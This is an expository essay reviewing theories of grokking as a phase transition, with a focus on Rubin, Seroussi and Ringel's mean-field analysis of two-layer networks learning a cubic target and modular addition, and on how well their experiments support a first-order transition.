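# Is Grokking a First-Order Phase Transition?

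## Delayed generalization and the kinds of phase transition

Grokking is delayed generalization in a neural network. The network fits its training examples early but learns to answer unseen examples of the same task correctly only after much more training. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported it in small networks learning tables of arithmetic, and Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, later induced it on image, language and molecule tasks. Because the late improvement can be steep, researchers often call it a phase transition, the physics term for changes such as boiling. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, use the term literally and argue that grokking results from a jump between two distinct states of the network. Other researchers obtain similar learning curves from continuous processes.

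### The arithmetic experiments

Power and colleagues built their datasets from operation tables, which list every equation $a \circ b = c$ for some operation on a finite set, like a school multiplication table. The network trains on a random part of the table and has to fill in the rest. Each element has its own arbitrary symbol instead of being written in digits, so nothing in the input shows that 13 comes after 12. The network can learn how the elements relate only from the equations in which they occur.

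Their best-known run used division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo $p$ wraps around after $p-1$, as a clock wraps after twelve, and when $p$ is prime every division by a nonzero number has exactly one answer. The table therefore has 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations, and half of them formed the training set. The model was a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) with two layers and about 400,000 parameters. Its training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Its accuracy on the other half of the table, called validation accuracy, improved very little until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Validation loss, a graded measure of error, rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then fell.

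Power and colleagues left weight decay out of that run and raised the training budget to a million steps to show how late generalization can begin. The climb is also less abrupt than it looks on a logarithmic time axis, which compresses the last nine tenths of the run, from step 100,000 to step 1,000,000, into a single decade.

Not every operation table produces delayed generalization. The network never generalized on $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97 within its training budget, even when it trained on 95% of the equations. On an easier operation with plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rise nearly together, and the delay grows as the training fraction shrinks toward the smallest that still allows generalization.

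Later work has largely settled on modular addition, $c = (a + b) \bmod p$, which Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, call the canonical benchmark. This task also covers multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo a prime $p$. Every such number is a power of one fixed number, so their multiplication table is the table for addition modulo $p-1$ with the symbols renamed, and a network that receives only arbitrary symbols cannot distinguish the two. A transformer receives $a$ and $b$ as separate symbols. The two-layer networks of the theoretical papers usually receive a vector of $2p$ entries, all zero except for a 1 that marks $a$ in the first half and a 1 that marks $b$ in the second. The full addition table has $p^2$ equations, so changing $p$ is a convenient way to change the size of the problem. When Power and colleagues plotted the output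 weights of a network trained on addition, the numbers lay along a circular path that one could trace by repeatedly adding 8.

### Weight decay, noise and features

Training lowers a loss $L(\theta)$ by moving the parameters $\theta$ downhill. Weight decay adds a steady pull toward zero, equivalent to a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Power and colleagues tested it on a harder table, the composition of permutations of five objects, and found that it cut the data needed for generalization by more than half compared with most of the other changes they tried. Gradient noise is random jitter in the steps. It arises whenever each step uses only a random batch of the examples, and experimenters can also add it on purpose; some of it helped as well. Rubin and colleagues combine both ingredients in one equation of motion,

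$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla_\theta\left(\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + L(\theta)\right) + \text{noise},$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the weight decay. After a long enough run, the state of such a network no longer depends on where it started. It wanders among parameter settings and visits each with a probability that falls exponentially as the penalized loss rises. Physicists describe a gas or a magnet at a fixed temperature with the same kind of distribution, and so their theory of phases becomes available for networks trained in this way.

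Another distinction concerns what changes inside the network. In the lazy regime the weights move so little that the output $f$ stays close to its straight-line approximation around the initial weights $w_0$,

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

In the lazy regime, the hidden features remain those of the random starting network, and training only recombines them. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows a two-layer network that reaches near-zero training loss this way without finding the features the target is built from. In the rich regime, the hidden features adapt to the task.

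Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that a grokking network starts lazy and turns rich late. Their main example is a two-layer network that learns the square of one direction in a $D$-dimensional input. Lazy training needs on the order of $D^2$ examples, while a network that adapts its features can learn from on the order of $D$. With a dataset between those sizes, the network first fits the examples using unsuitable features and fails on new inputs, then generalizes when its features align with the right direction. A factor $\alpha$ that multiplies the network's output controls how lazy training is. Raising $\alpha$ lengthened the delay continuously, and lowering it made the delay vanish. This happened without weight decay and while the overall size of the weights grew, which is hard to reconcile with the view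 that shrinking weights are always the cause. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between weight size and delayed generalization as unclear.

Kumar and colleagues' example is a teacher-student problem. A fixed function, the teacher, produces the labels, and a student network trains on them. If the teacher depends on the input only through one direction $w^*$, the overlap $w \cdot w^*$ between a hidden neuron's weights $w$ and that direction shows whether the neuron has learned the feature.

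### Two minima, one minimum that splits, and a smooth slide

A control parameter is the quantity one varies to drive a transition: temperature for a magnet, or for a network the number of training examples, the noise, the width or the strength of regularization. An order parameter is a measured quantity whose value tells which phase the system is in, such as the density of water or the overlap $w \cdot w^*$ of a neuron. Many detailed states share one value $m$ of the order parameter. Adding up their probabilities, taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives the free energy of that value. In a large system this free energy grows in proportion to the size $N$, so that

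$$p(m) \propto e^{-N F(m)}.$$

Because $N$ is in the exponent, small differences in $F$ become enormous differences in probability, so a large system is found where $F$ is lowest. Rubin and colleagues use this form with the input dimension as $N$.

A short polynomial is enough to show a first-order transition. Take

$$F(m) = r m^2 - 2m^4 + m^6 = m^2\left[(m^2-1)^2 + r - 1\right],$$

with $r$ as the control parameter. When $r$ is large the only minimum is at $m = 0$. Once $r$ drops below 4/3, two more minima exist, on either side of zero, and at first they lie higher than the one in the middle. At $r = 1$ the bracket vanishes for $m = \pm 1$, so all three minima have $F = 0$, with barriers of height 4/27 between them. Below $r = 1$ the outer minima are the lowest. The minima have exchanged rank without ever meeting, and the order parameter of a large system jumps from 0 to 1 or −1. This is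 what "first-order" means here: two distinct states exchange stability, and the order parameter jumps.

Reversing the sign of the quartic term removes the jump. With $F(m) = r m^2 + m^4$, a case that *Landau meets Newton* (2012) works through for a magnet, the only minimum for positive $r$ is again at zero. When $r$ turns negative, zero becomes a local maximum and two minima appear at $m = \pm\sqrt{-r/2}$. These minima move apart from zero as $r$ falls, so the order parameter grows continuously. Its slope is infinite at $r = 0$, and this singularity makes the change a phase transition, even though there is no jump. *An introduction to the Ginzburg-Landau theory of phase transitions and nonequilibrium patterns* (Hohenberg and Krekhov, 2014) adds that, as a system approaches such a point, the distance over which its parts are correlated diverges and the order parameter responds ever more slowly.

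The lecture notes *Phase transitions* define a first-order transition as one where a first derivative of the free energy is discontinuous. At a continuous transition (older name "second-order"), the first derivatives are continuous. Both polynomials fit these definitions. In the six-power landscape, the lowest value of $F$ is flat above $r = 1$ and has slope 1 just below it, so there is a kink at $r = 1$. In the four-power landscape, the lowest value is $-r^2/4$ for negative $r$ and 0 for positive $r$, and the two pieces meet without a kink.

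Tilting the four-power landscape slightly gives $F(m) = r m^2 + m^4 - hm$, where $h$ is small and positive. The lowest minimum is then at a positive $m$ for every $r$. As $r$ falls, this minimum moves to larger $m$. It moves quickly near $r = 0$, which can look like a phase transition. But its position changes without a jump or singular point even in an infinitely large system, so physicists call this a smooth crossover rather than a phase transition.

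### Metastability, hysteresis and the mixed phase

Between $r = 0$ and $r = 4/3$ the six-power landscape has minima both at zero and away from it. A state is metastable if it sits in a minimum that is not the lowest, with a barrier between it and a lower one. Water heated past its boiling point without bubbling is metastable, and so is vapour cooled below that point without condensing. The system escapes when a random fluctuation carries it over the barrier, and the typical wait grows exponentially with $N$ times the barrier's height. For the barrier of 4/27 at $r = 1$, the exponential factor is about 19 when $N = 20$ and about seven trillion when $N = 200$.

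As a result, the system shows hysteresis, meaning that its state depends on the direction in which $r$ has changed. If $r$ falls from a high value, a large system can remain at $m = 0$ well past the transition at $r = 1$, until the barrier disappears at $r = 0$. If $r$ then rises, the system can remain in an outer minimum until $r = 4/3$. *Pressure Induced Quantum Phase Transitions* (2007) gives the corresponding window for general coefficients. A slow sweep of $r$ through the other two landscapes produces no such loop. The barrier vanishes at the spinodal point, which *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* (2021) contrasts with the first-order transition point, where relaxation times stay finite and there is no warning of the change in the dynamics. How long the switch takes depends on the system.

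The mixed phase is easiest to see in a closed vessel of vapour, an example Rubin and colleagues use. As the vessel's volume shrinks at a fixed temperature, the pressure rises until liquid is as favourable as vapour, and droplets form. If all the vapour condensed at once, the pressure would drop and droplets would become unfavourable again. The vessel therefore holds both, with just enough liquid to keep the two phases equally favoured, and the share of liquid rises steadily as the volume falls. The average density changes gradually even though the transition is first-order and each region is plainly liquid or vapour, so a gradual change in an average does not prove that a transition is continuous. In Rubin and colleagues' theory, hidden neurons take the place of droplets, and some are specialized to a feature of the target while others are not.

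### What one steep curve can show

Nor is a steep curve proof of a jump. Strict discontinuities exist only in the limit of infinite size, and every network is finite. Near $r = 1$ in the six-power landscape, the share of probability in the outer minima is, to leading order,

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{N(r-1)}},$$

which is an ordinary S-shaped curve. At $N = 20$ the share climbs from 10% to 90% as $r$ falls by 0.22, and at $N = 200$ the same climb takes 0.022. Someone who had only the first of these curves could fit it about as well with a tilted landscape and no transition at all. The two explanations separate when $N$ grows, because the first-order curve keeps sharpening while the crossover settles at a fixed width. Bi and colleagues direct this objection at much of the grokking literature, where it is common to fit a sigmoid to a single training run and declare a transition; their remedy is finite-size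 scaling, the comparison of such curves across system sizes.

Accuracy adds another distortion because it measures only whether an answer is right. A network can improve steadily while its accuracy stays flat and then rises sharply. Kumar and colleagues track the loss instead, because the loss drives training.

### The dispute, and two meanings of "transition"

The disagreement is about what produces the steep accuracy curve. Rubin and colleagues find two distinct states for a neuron's weights, one aligned with the target's feature and one not, and they attribute grokking to the aligned state becoming as favourable as the other. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) instead derives that the network quickly fits the data with the lazy solution, then drifts slowly toward the rich one through parameter settings that also fit the data. On that account the weights move continuously throughout,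 and the improvement looks sudden because it comes so long after the fit. The accuracy plot from a single run is compatible with either account.

The two camps also often vary different things. "Transition" may refer to a change in the end result of training as the amount of data grows, where a network below some sample-size threshold does not generalize however long it trains. Or it may refer to a change during one run on a fixed dataset, after a delay such as the one Power and colleagues recorded. Rubin and colleagues treat grokking as an equilibrium phenomenon driven by sample size, noise or width. Their calculation describes a network in the limit of unlimited training, so it does not include training time as a variable.

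Metastability is one way to connect the two meanings. Suppose there is enough data for the generalizing state to have the lowest free energy, but training first settles in a memorizing state behind a barrier. The delay would then be the time noise takes to carry the network over the barrier. However, a slow drift with no barrier also produces a delay. In that case, even if there were a first-order threshold in the amount of data, it would not explain the million-step wait.

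## Mean-field theory of a network learning a cubic target

Rubin and colleagues argue for a first-order transition using a network simple enough to analyse almost completely by hand. It has one hidden layer and learns a function of a single direction in its input. In the limit they consider, the distribution over all its weights reduces to a landscape in one variable, like the polynomials above, where a second minimum drops to the height of the first. They also apply the method to modular addition, but they train their own networks to check the theory only for the cubic target.

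### The teacher and the student

Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ independent random numbers from a standard bell curve. The teacher looks at one direction $w^*$ of length 1, computes $z = w^* \cdot x$, and returns

$$y = z + \epsilon\,(z^3 - 3z).$$

Subtracting $3z$ makes the cubic part uncorrelated with the linear part, so a network can learn one without the other. At $\epsilon = -0.3$, the value in the main experiments, the cubic part accounts for about 35% of the target's variance.

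The student is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\mathrm{erf}(w_i \cdot x),$$

where $N$ now stands for the number of hidden neurons. The error function, erf, is an S-shaped curve, nearly straight around zero and flat far from it. Both the input weights $w_i$ and the output weights $a_i$ train, on squared error, by gradient descent with weight decay and added noise. Rubin and colleagues set the weight decay so that, without any data, each entry of $w_i$ would have variance $\sigma_w^2/d$ and each $a_i$ variance $\sigma_a^2/N$. The strength of the noise is $\sigma^2$.

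The equilibrium distribution of the weights is the Bayesian posterior for a Gaussian prior on the weights and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

### From the whole network to one neuron

The distribution is hard to handle because each neuron's best weights depend on all the other neurons. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard solution in physics, which is to replace the pairwise influences on a neuron with the average influence of the rest, then require that neurons responding to this average also reproduce it.

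Rubin and colleagues use a version of mean-field theory called the adaptive-kernel method, which Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel (2021) introduced in *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning*. In a wide network, the fluctuations of individual neurons average out, and the layers affect each other only through a few steady quantities. In a two-layer network, one is the kernel $Q$, a table of how similarly the hidden layer responds to each pair of training inputs. The other is the discrepancy $\Delta(x) = y(x) - \bar f(x)$, the part of the target that the network's average output $\bar f$ has not yet learned.

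The approximation requires the kernel's fluctuations around its average to be weak, as *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) explains. Rubin and colleagues make it exact by taking $N$ to infinity and $\sigma_a^2$ to zero. With smaller output weights, learning depends more on the input weights, so the hidden features still adapt in this limit, which they would not do if only the width increased.

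With the two averages held fixed, the neurons become independent, and each has the same probability $p(w) \propto e^{-S(w)}$ of holding input weights $w$, where

$$S(w) = \frac{d\,|w|^2}{2\sigma_w^2} - \frac{\sigma_a^2}{2N\sigma^4}\left(\sum_{\mu=1}^{n} \Delta(x_\mu)\,\mathrm{erf}(w\cdot x_\mu)\right)^2.$$

The first term penalizes large weights. The second rewards a neuron through a sum over the $n$ training examples, which is large when the neuron's output rises and falls with the network's remaining error. The sum is squared because the formula has already averaged over the neuron's output weight. That weight can take either sign, so a neuron whose output moves opposite to the error is as useful as one whose output moves with it.

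### Closing the loop

The discrepancy is itself an unknown, and two more equations determine it:

$$\bar f = Q\,(Q + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad Q_{\mu\nu} = \sigma_a^2\,\big\langle \mathrm{erf}(w\cdot x_\mu)\,\mathrm{erf}(w\cdot x_\nu)\big\rangle .$$

The left equation is the ordinary regression formula for a given kernel. The average in the right equation is over $p(w)$. So the discrepancy affects the neurons, the neurons determine the kernel, and the kernel determines the discrepancy. A solution is a set of values that satisfies all three relations at once.

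In an infinitely wide network with ordinary scaling, the reward vanishes from $S(w)$, so the neurons keep their initial random distribution and the kernel never changes, as in the lazy regime. Seroussi and colleagues showed that a finite-width network becomes more responsive along the discrepancy, so it learns the missing part faster than the infinite network would. They approximated $p(w)$ by a single bell curve, which stretches smoothly in the useful direction. Rubin and colleagues allow a mixture of several bell curves, which makes a jump possible because some neurons can gather around one set of weights and others around another.

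One more simplification makes the equations solvable. Rubin and colleagues replace each sum over training examples by $n$ times an average over all possible inputs, a step known as the equivalent-kernel approximation. The number of examples then matters only through the ratio $n/\sigma^2$, so cutting the noise has the same effect as adding data. The discrepancy also takes a simple form,

$$\Delta(x) = b\,z + c\,(z^3 - 3z),$$

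with $b$ and $c$ the unlearned amounts of the linear and the cubic part. Before any learning $b = 1$ and $c = \epsilon$. Perfect learning would bring both to zero.

### A landscape in one variable

Since $\Delta$ depends on the input only through $z$, a neuron's reward depends on its overlap with the teacher, $m = w \cdot w^*$, and on the length of $w$. In the other $d-1$ directions the weights are small independent jitters, and for large $d$ their squares add up to almost exactly $\sigma_w^2$. Only the overlap remains free. The result is $S = d\,F(m)$ with

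$$F(m) = \frac{m^2}{2\sigma_w^2} - \frac{2u}{\pi}\,\frac{m^2}{1+2(\sigma_w^2+m^2)}\left(b - \frac{2c\,m^2}{1+2(\sigma_w^2+m^2)}\right)^2$$

and

$$u = \frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 d N}.$$

The control parameter $u$, which Rubin and colleagues call the effective interaction, combines the quantities an experimenter can vary. Doubling the number of examples or halving $\sigma^2$ quadruples $u$, and halving the width doubles it if $\sigma_a^2$ is fixed. The system size is $d$, and when it is large, almost every neuron sits at the lowest minimum of $F$. For $\epsilon = -0.3$, the lowest minimum is at $m = 0$ until $u$ reaches a critical value $u_c$ of about 30.2, where two other minima, at roughly $m = \pm 1$, become equally low.

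The reason for a jump is easier to see at $\sigma_w^2 = 0.5$, the value in the experiments. Writing $s = m^2/(1+m^2)$, the landscape becomes

$$F(m) = m^2 - \frac{u}{\pi}\,s\,(b - c\,s)^2 .$$

Suppose first that the target is purely linear, so that $c = 0$. Then

$$F(m) = m^2\left(1 - \frac{ub^2}{\pi}\,\frac{1}{1+m^2}\right),$$

and as long as $ub^2 < \pi$ this is positive everywhere except at $m = 0$. Raising $u$ flattens the valley around zero, and the neurons' overlaps spread more widely. The wider spread lets the network learn more of the linear part, which lowers $b$ and keeps $ub^2$ below $\pi$. A linear target therefore produces gradual learning and no transition at all.

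The cubic part changes this when $\epsilon$ is negative. Then $c$ is also negative, so the bracket $(b - cs)$ grows with the overlap and the reward is disproportionately large for a strongly aligned neuron. A second minimum can form far from zero and drop to the height of the one at zero while that point is still a minimum, which makes the transition first-order.

The sign of $\epsilon$ matters because erf flattens at its ends, which gives it a negative cubic part. One aligned neuron therefore supplies the linear part and a negative cubic part together. Both of the paper's cubic-teacher experiments use a negative $\epsilon$.

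The formula for the discrepancy holds up to $u_c$. Beyond that point, there is only a heuristic argument: neurons that move to the outer minima reduce the discrepancy, which makes those minima less favorable, so all three minima stay equally deep for a while and the neurons divide among them. This is the mixed phase, which Rubin and colleagues work out more fully for modular addition.

### Two hundred networks

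The reference network for the experiment had $N = 700$ hidden neurons, $d = 150$ inputs, $n = 3000$ examples and $\sigma_a^2 = 8/N$. Noise was the control parameter. With these settings the predicted transition falls at $\sigma^2 = 0.18$, since

$$u = \frac{3000^2 \times 8/700}{0.18^2 \times 150 \times 700} \approx \frac{102{,}857}{3{,}402} \approx 30.2 .$$

Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks, four on each of 50 random datasets, for 360,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They measured the cubic component of the networks' average output. As the noise decreased, this component began to move toward the teacher's value of −0.3 at around $\sigma^2 = 0.18$, where the theory predicts the transition.

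The agreement is looser than the matching numbers suggest. The networks ran at five noise levels, and 0.18 lies between two of them:

| Noise $\sigma^2$ | Effective interaction $u$ | Predicted side of the transition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10.9 | before |
| 0.25 | 15.7 | before |
| 0.20 | 24.5 | before |
| 0.15 | 43.5 | after |
| 0.10 | 98.0 | after |

The theory predicts an onset between the third and fourth rows, but any critical value between 24.5 and 43.5 would fit equally well.

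They also studied the same system at different sizes, keeping $u$ and $\sigma^2$ fixed by multiplying the network width and the number of examples by $\beta$, the input dimension by $\sqrt\beta$ and $\sigma_a^2$ by $1/\sqrt\beta$. As $\beta$ rose through 1/8, 1/2, 1 and 2, the change in the cubic part grew sharper, as it should at a true transition. However, the range of sizes is short, because the quantity in the exponent is $d$, which grew only from about 53 to about 212 while the network width grew sixteenfold. Rubin and colleagues also do not fit the width of the change against size, so the output curves alone do not exclude a crossover that would stop sharpening at larger sizes.

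A second measurement uses the overlaps $m$ of individual neurons. Pooling them across all 200 networks gives 140,000 values at the reference size, and the negative logarithm of their histogram can be compared with the predicted $S$. Before the transition the two agree, and the agreement extends to rarer overlaps as the networks grow. After the transition, the theory predicts a finite chance that a randomly chosen neuron sits near $m = 1$. The distribution of overlaps bears more directly on the dispute than the output does, because a single minimum that moved gradually outward would take all the neurons with it. Close to the transition, theory and experiment differ visibly in the amount of the cubic part learned, which Rubin and colleagues attribute to finite size.

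Göring and colleagues provide a partial check from a related theory. They trained two-layer networks of width 512 on sparse parity, a task in which the label depends on a few of the input bits taken together. Their mean-field equations predicted roughly at what noise or dataset size feature learning sets in, but badly underestimated how fast the networks improved afterwards. In the trained networks, a few neurons with favorable initial weights learned the task while the others stayed near their initial weights. The equations didn't capture this because they treat every neuron as having the same average surroundings. They recovered the full learning curves by giving each input coordinate its own weight variance in the theory.

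Their onset also differs because the unlearned state becomes unstable at the critical point, whereas in Rubin and colleagues' landscape it remains stable and another state becomes equally favorable. Loss of stability usually leads to a continuous transition, though it can also produce a jump. The first-order transition in the cubic case may therefore depend on its particular teacher and activation function, and may not carry over to feature learning in general.

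### Three thousand examples against half a million

The infinite-width network would also learn the cubic part with enough examples. Its fixed kernel gives no more weight to cubic functions of $z$ than to other cubic functions of the inputs, and with 150 inputs there are more than 500,000 independent ones (the count grows as $d^3/6$). It needs about that many examples to learn the teacher's cubic function, while the finite networks began to learn it with 3,000.

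Rubin and colleagues attribute the saving to assisted learning. The linear part is easy to learn and reveals the direction $w^*$. A neuron that has aligned with $w^*$ to fit the linear part also produces a cubic function of the right variable. They conjecture that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $d$ instead of $d^3$, but say that a proof requires further work. Their limit controls the ratio $n/\sigma^2$, while a proof would have to show that $n$ itself can stay proportional to $d$.

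The comparison also depends on the baseline. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) warns that comparing finite networks only with the infinite-width limit can mislead. In the networks it examines, a simpler correction that adjusts the infinite-width kernel without favouring any direction accounts for most of the difference from that limit. Such a correction would probably not help with this teacher, because it would still treat all cubic functions of a given kind alike. Rubin and colleagues note the contrast with kernel-rescaling theories but do not resolve it.

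### The runs that show a delay

So far nothing in the theory or the experiment involves a delay. The large-data approximation also rules out the usual sign of grokking, because it replaces the training set with an average over all possible inputs. Training error and test error are then the same quantity, and the network has no individual examples to memorize. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation "washes out the generalization phenomena" and use further simulations in an appendix to recover them.

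For these experiments, they cut the training set to 600 examples and kept $d = 150$. They set the teacher's $\epsilon$ to $-1.2$, so the cubic part accounted for about 90% of the target's variance. They fixed the noise at a low $\sigma^2 = 0.05$ and used width as the control parameter instead, with 2,800, 1,400 or 700 hidden neurons. They explain that varying the noise would not have suited the demonstration, because vanishing noise leads back to the large-data limit and strong noise keeps the network from fitting even its training set. They trained an ensemble of 50 networks for 7 million epochs.

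At a width of 700, the test loss stayed level or rose slightly for a long time and then dropped sharply, as in the arithmetic experiments. The narrower networks kept learning the cubic part, as measured on test inputs, after their progress on the training inputs had levelled off. The histograms of the overlap showed a landscape with a single minimum at zero at 2,800 neurons. Two new local minima were present at 1,400 neurons and were deeper at 700. Rubin and colleagues read this as the same first-order transition, now with delayed generalization.

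With $\sigma_a^2 = 0.011$, the formula for $u$ gives about 3.8, 7.5 and 15.1 for the three widths. All three are well below 30.2, the threshold for $\epsilon = -0.3$. But the cubic part here is four times as large, which favors aligned neurons more strongly and should lower the threshold. The paper gives no critical value for this teacher, so these runs confirm the order of events but don't test where the transition occurs.

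They also leave the cause of the delay open. The appendix shows that networks with extra minima in their final distribution are the ones whose test loss drops late, but not that they spent the intervening time behind a barrier. If they had, the drop should come at random times across runs, and the average wait should grow steeply as the noise falls or as $d$ rises. Rubin and colleagues don't report waiting times, so a slow drift without a barrier remains possible.

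### Equilibrium and hysteresis

The main experiment is slight evidence against long confinement in a metastable state. Its histograms match an equilibrium theory, and a system stuck in such a state is not in equilibrium. To the extent that the match holds near the transition, neurons must have been able to cross between the minima within 360,000 epochs. In this theory, each neuron has its own barrier and can cross it independently of the rest of the network. The barrier's height is $d$ times the hump in $F$, so escape becomes harder with more inputs.

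Training may not reach equilibrium, as Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*. They mention slow wandering among parameter settings with almost zero loss, and possible entropy barriers, where the way out is hard to find because it is narrow rather than because the loss rises along it. They report that, in practice, network outputs and the inputs to individual neurons settle on about the same timescale as the loss.

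The paper does not describe a direct test for metastability, which would be to sweep the noise down through the transition and back up, and look for hysteresis. Its networks start from random weights and train at a fixed noise level and width. Yet Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, credit it with "demonstrating hysteresis". They also describe its two minima as a memorizing and a generalizing state that exchange stability as regularization or training time increases. In the paper, however, the minima are values of one neuron's overlap, near zero or near the teacher, and training time is not a variable in the equations. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, attribute an entropy barrier to the paper, which its text does not mention. Bi and colleagues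 describe the paper more accurately when they write that it motivates first-order expectations in a mean-field limit.

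## Mixed phase and partial specialization of neurons in modular addition

Rubin and colleagues predict a mixed phase in which specialized and unspecialized neurons coexist in one network at a single noise level, even after unlimited training. Their model of modular addition still applies past the transition, where the cubic formula no longer does, and it is simple enough to show why the neurons don't all specialize together.

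A first-order transition can occur without such a mixture. *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks* describes an older case in which the whole network is either specialized or unspecialized. In very large networks of that kind, the specialized state appears when the control parameter reaches about 20 and has the lower free energy above 22.5, while the unspecialized state remains locally stable.

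### One landscape for each frequency

The network adds two numbers $n$ and $m$ modulo a prime $P$. Each hidden neuron has one input weight for each value of $n$ and one for each value of $m$. It adds the weights for the given $n$ and $m$ and squares the sum. The training set contains all $P^2$ equations.

A list of $P$ weights can also be written as a sum of waves, where the wave of frequency $k$ completes $k$ cycles across the list. The strength of that wave is $w_k$ in the weights for $n$ and $v_k$ in the weights for $m$. Rubin and colleagues choose this description because of two symmetries of the task. Adding a constant to either number shifts the answer by the same constant, so the kernel does not mix different waves. Multiplying both numbers by the same nonzero factor also multiplies the answer by it, and for prime $P$ this can turn any nonzero frequency into any other. All nonzero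 frequencies are therefore equivalent, so a single number $a$ describes the discrepancy. The paper gives $a$ a minus sign, so it runs from −1 when the network has learned nothing to 0 when it has learned everything, but only $a^2$ affects the neurons.

The kernel of an infinitely wide network also stays the same when $n$ and $m$ are multiplied by different factors. Because of this symmetry, it gives equal weight to all $(P-1)^2$ pairs of nonzero frequencies, although the target uses only the $P-1$ pairs in which both frequencies are the same. The network therefore needs on the order of $P^2$ examples to generalize, which is essentially the entire table. To generalize from fewer, a network has to give more weight to the matching pairs.

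Squaring makes this possible because the square of a sum contains the product of its two parts. A neuron with the same frequency in both halves of its weights produces a wave in $n+m$, which the target needs. The reward therefore depends on $|w_k|^2|v_k|^2$. The deepest minima have equal strengths, so one variable $x = |w_k|^2 = |v_k|^2$ is enough, and its probability is proportional to $e^{-PF(x)}$ with

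$$F(x) = x - g\,x^2 + \frac{\gamma}{3}x^3, \qquad g = u a^2, \qquad u = \frac{2\sigma_a^2P^2}{N\sigma^4}.$$

The first two terms are again a penalty and a reward, and $g$ measures how strongly the remaining error pulls a neuron toward specialization. The third term is an extra sixth-order penalty that stops the weights from growing without limit. Here $\gamma$ is the strength of that extra penalty rather than of ordinary weight decay.

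However large $g$ is, the penalty $x$ exceeds the reward $gx^2$ when $x$ is small enough, so zero remains a minimum. A competing minimum has to form away from zero, so a neuron has to jump to change state. In the cubic model the jump depended on the sign of the target's cubic part, but here it follows from the product in the reward.

The slope of $F$ is zero where

$$1 - 2gx + \gamma x^2 = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_\pm = \frac{g \pm \sqrt{g^2-\gamma}}{\gamma}.$$

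These points exist once $g$ reaches $\sqrt{\gamma}$. The larger one is the new minimum and the smaller one is the top of the barrier. To find the tie with zero, write $F(x) = x\,(1 - gx + \gamma x^2/3)$. The new minimum has $F = 0$ when the bracket just touches zero, which happens at

$$g_c = \sqrt{\frac{4\gamma}{3}}, \qquad x_c = \sqrt{\frac{3}{\gamma}}.$$

With the paper's value $\gamma = 0.0001$, the second minimum appears at $g = 0.0100$. At $g \approx 0.0115$, it is as deep as the minimum at $x = 0$, so the favoured values of $x$ are 0 and about 173.

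### Why the neurons do not all switch at once

If the discrepancy were held constant, nearly all neurons would specialize as soon as $g$ passed $g_c$. For $P = 401$, the modulus in the paper's calculation, raising $g$ by about 0.003% would increase the share of specialized neurons from 10% to 90%.

But specialized neurons learn part of the target, which lowers $a^2$ and therefore $g$. When the noise falls slightly below its value at the tie, the effective interaction $u$ rises and pushes $g$ just above $g_c$, so some neurons specialize. This shrinks the discrepancy until $g$ returns to $g_c$. If more neurons specialized, $g$ would drop below $g_c$ and the unspecialized state would become favourable again. As the noise continues to fall, the specialized share therefore grows while $g$ stays at $g_c$. In the closed vessel of vapour and liquid, the pressure stays constant for the same reason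 while the share of liquid grows.

The error follows directly. In the mixed phase $ua^2 = g_c$, and $u$ is proportional to $1/\sigma^4$, so

$$|a| = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_c^2},$$

where $\sigma_c^2$ is the noise at which the mixed phase begins. Above that noise, $|a|$ is essentially 1. The error therefore has a kink at $\sigma_c^2$ but no jump, and below it the discrepancy falls in a straight line. Meanwhile each neuron has $x$ close to 0 or close to 173, with almost nothing in between. Someone who measured only the network's error would call this a continuous transition, while a histogram of $x$ across neurons would show two separate groups.

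We can check this against the paper with a simplified calculation that keeps only the minima of $F$ and treats $P$ as very large. The paper uses $N = 1000$, $P = 401$, $\sigma_a^2 = 0.002/N$ and $\gamma = 0.0001$. The last column below also uses the paper's formula for how much specialized neurons reduce the discrepancy.

| Noise $\sigma^2$ | Pull $g$ | Discrepancy $\lvert a\rvert$ | Neurons specialized at a given frequency |
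|---|---|---|---|
| 0.250 | 0.0103 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.236 | 0.0115 | 1.00 | 0% (onset) |
| 0.220 | 0.0115 | 0.93 | 27% |
| 0.200 | 0.0115 | 0.85 | 60% |
| 0.180 | 0.0115 | 0.76 | 93% |
| 0.150 | 0.0124 | 0.66 | 100% |

In this calculation, the mixed phase starts at $\sigma^2 = 0.236$ and ends near 0.176. Rubin and colleagues solve the equation for $a$ numerically and find that the phase starts at about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. At $\sigma^2 = 0.175$, the straight-line formula gives $a \approx -0.74$, and they report about −0.7. Some prefactors differ between the paper's main text and its appendix, so a closer match would mean little.

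The last column is much less reliable than the others because the published formula omits a factor of $4P^2$, about 640,000 here, that follows from the paper's own expressions for the kernel. Restoring this factor leaves the onset and the value of $g_c$ unchanged, but each specialized neuron then removes far more of the discrepancy, so a network of 1,000 neurons needs on average less than one specialized neuron per frequency. At these parameters the mixed phase would then have no lower end, and a theory that averages over many specialized neurons could not describe it reliably. The feedback argument still holds, but the published width of the mixed phase is probably wrong.

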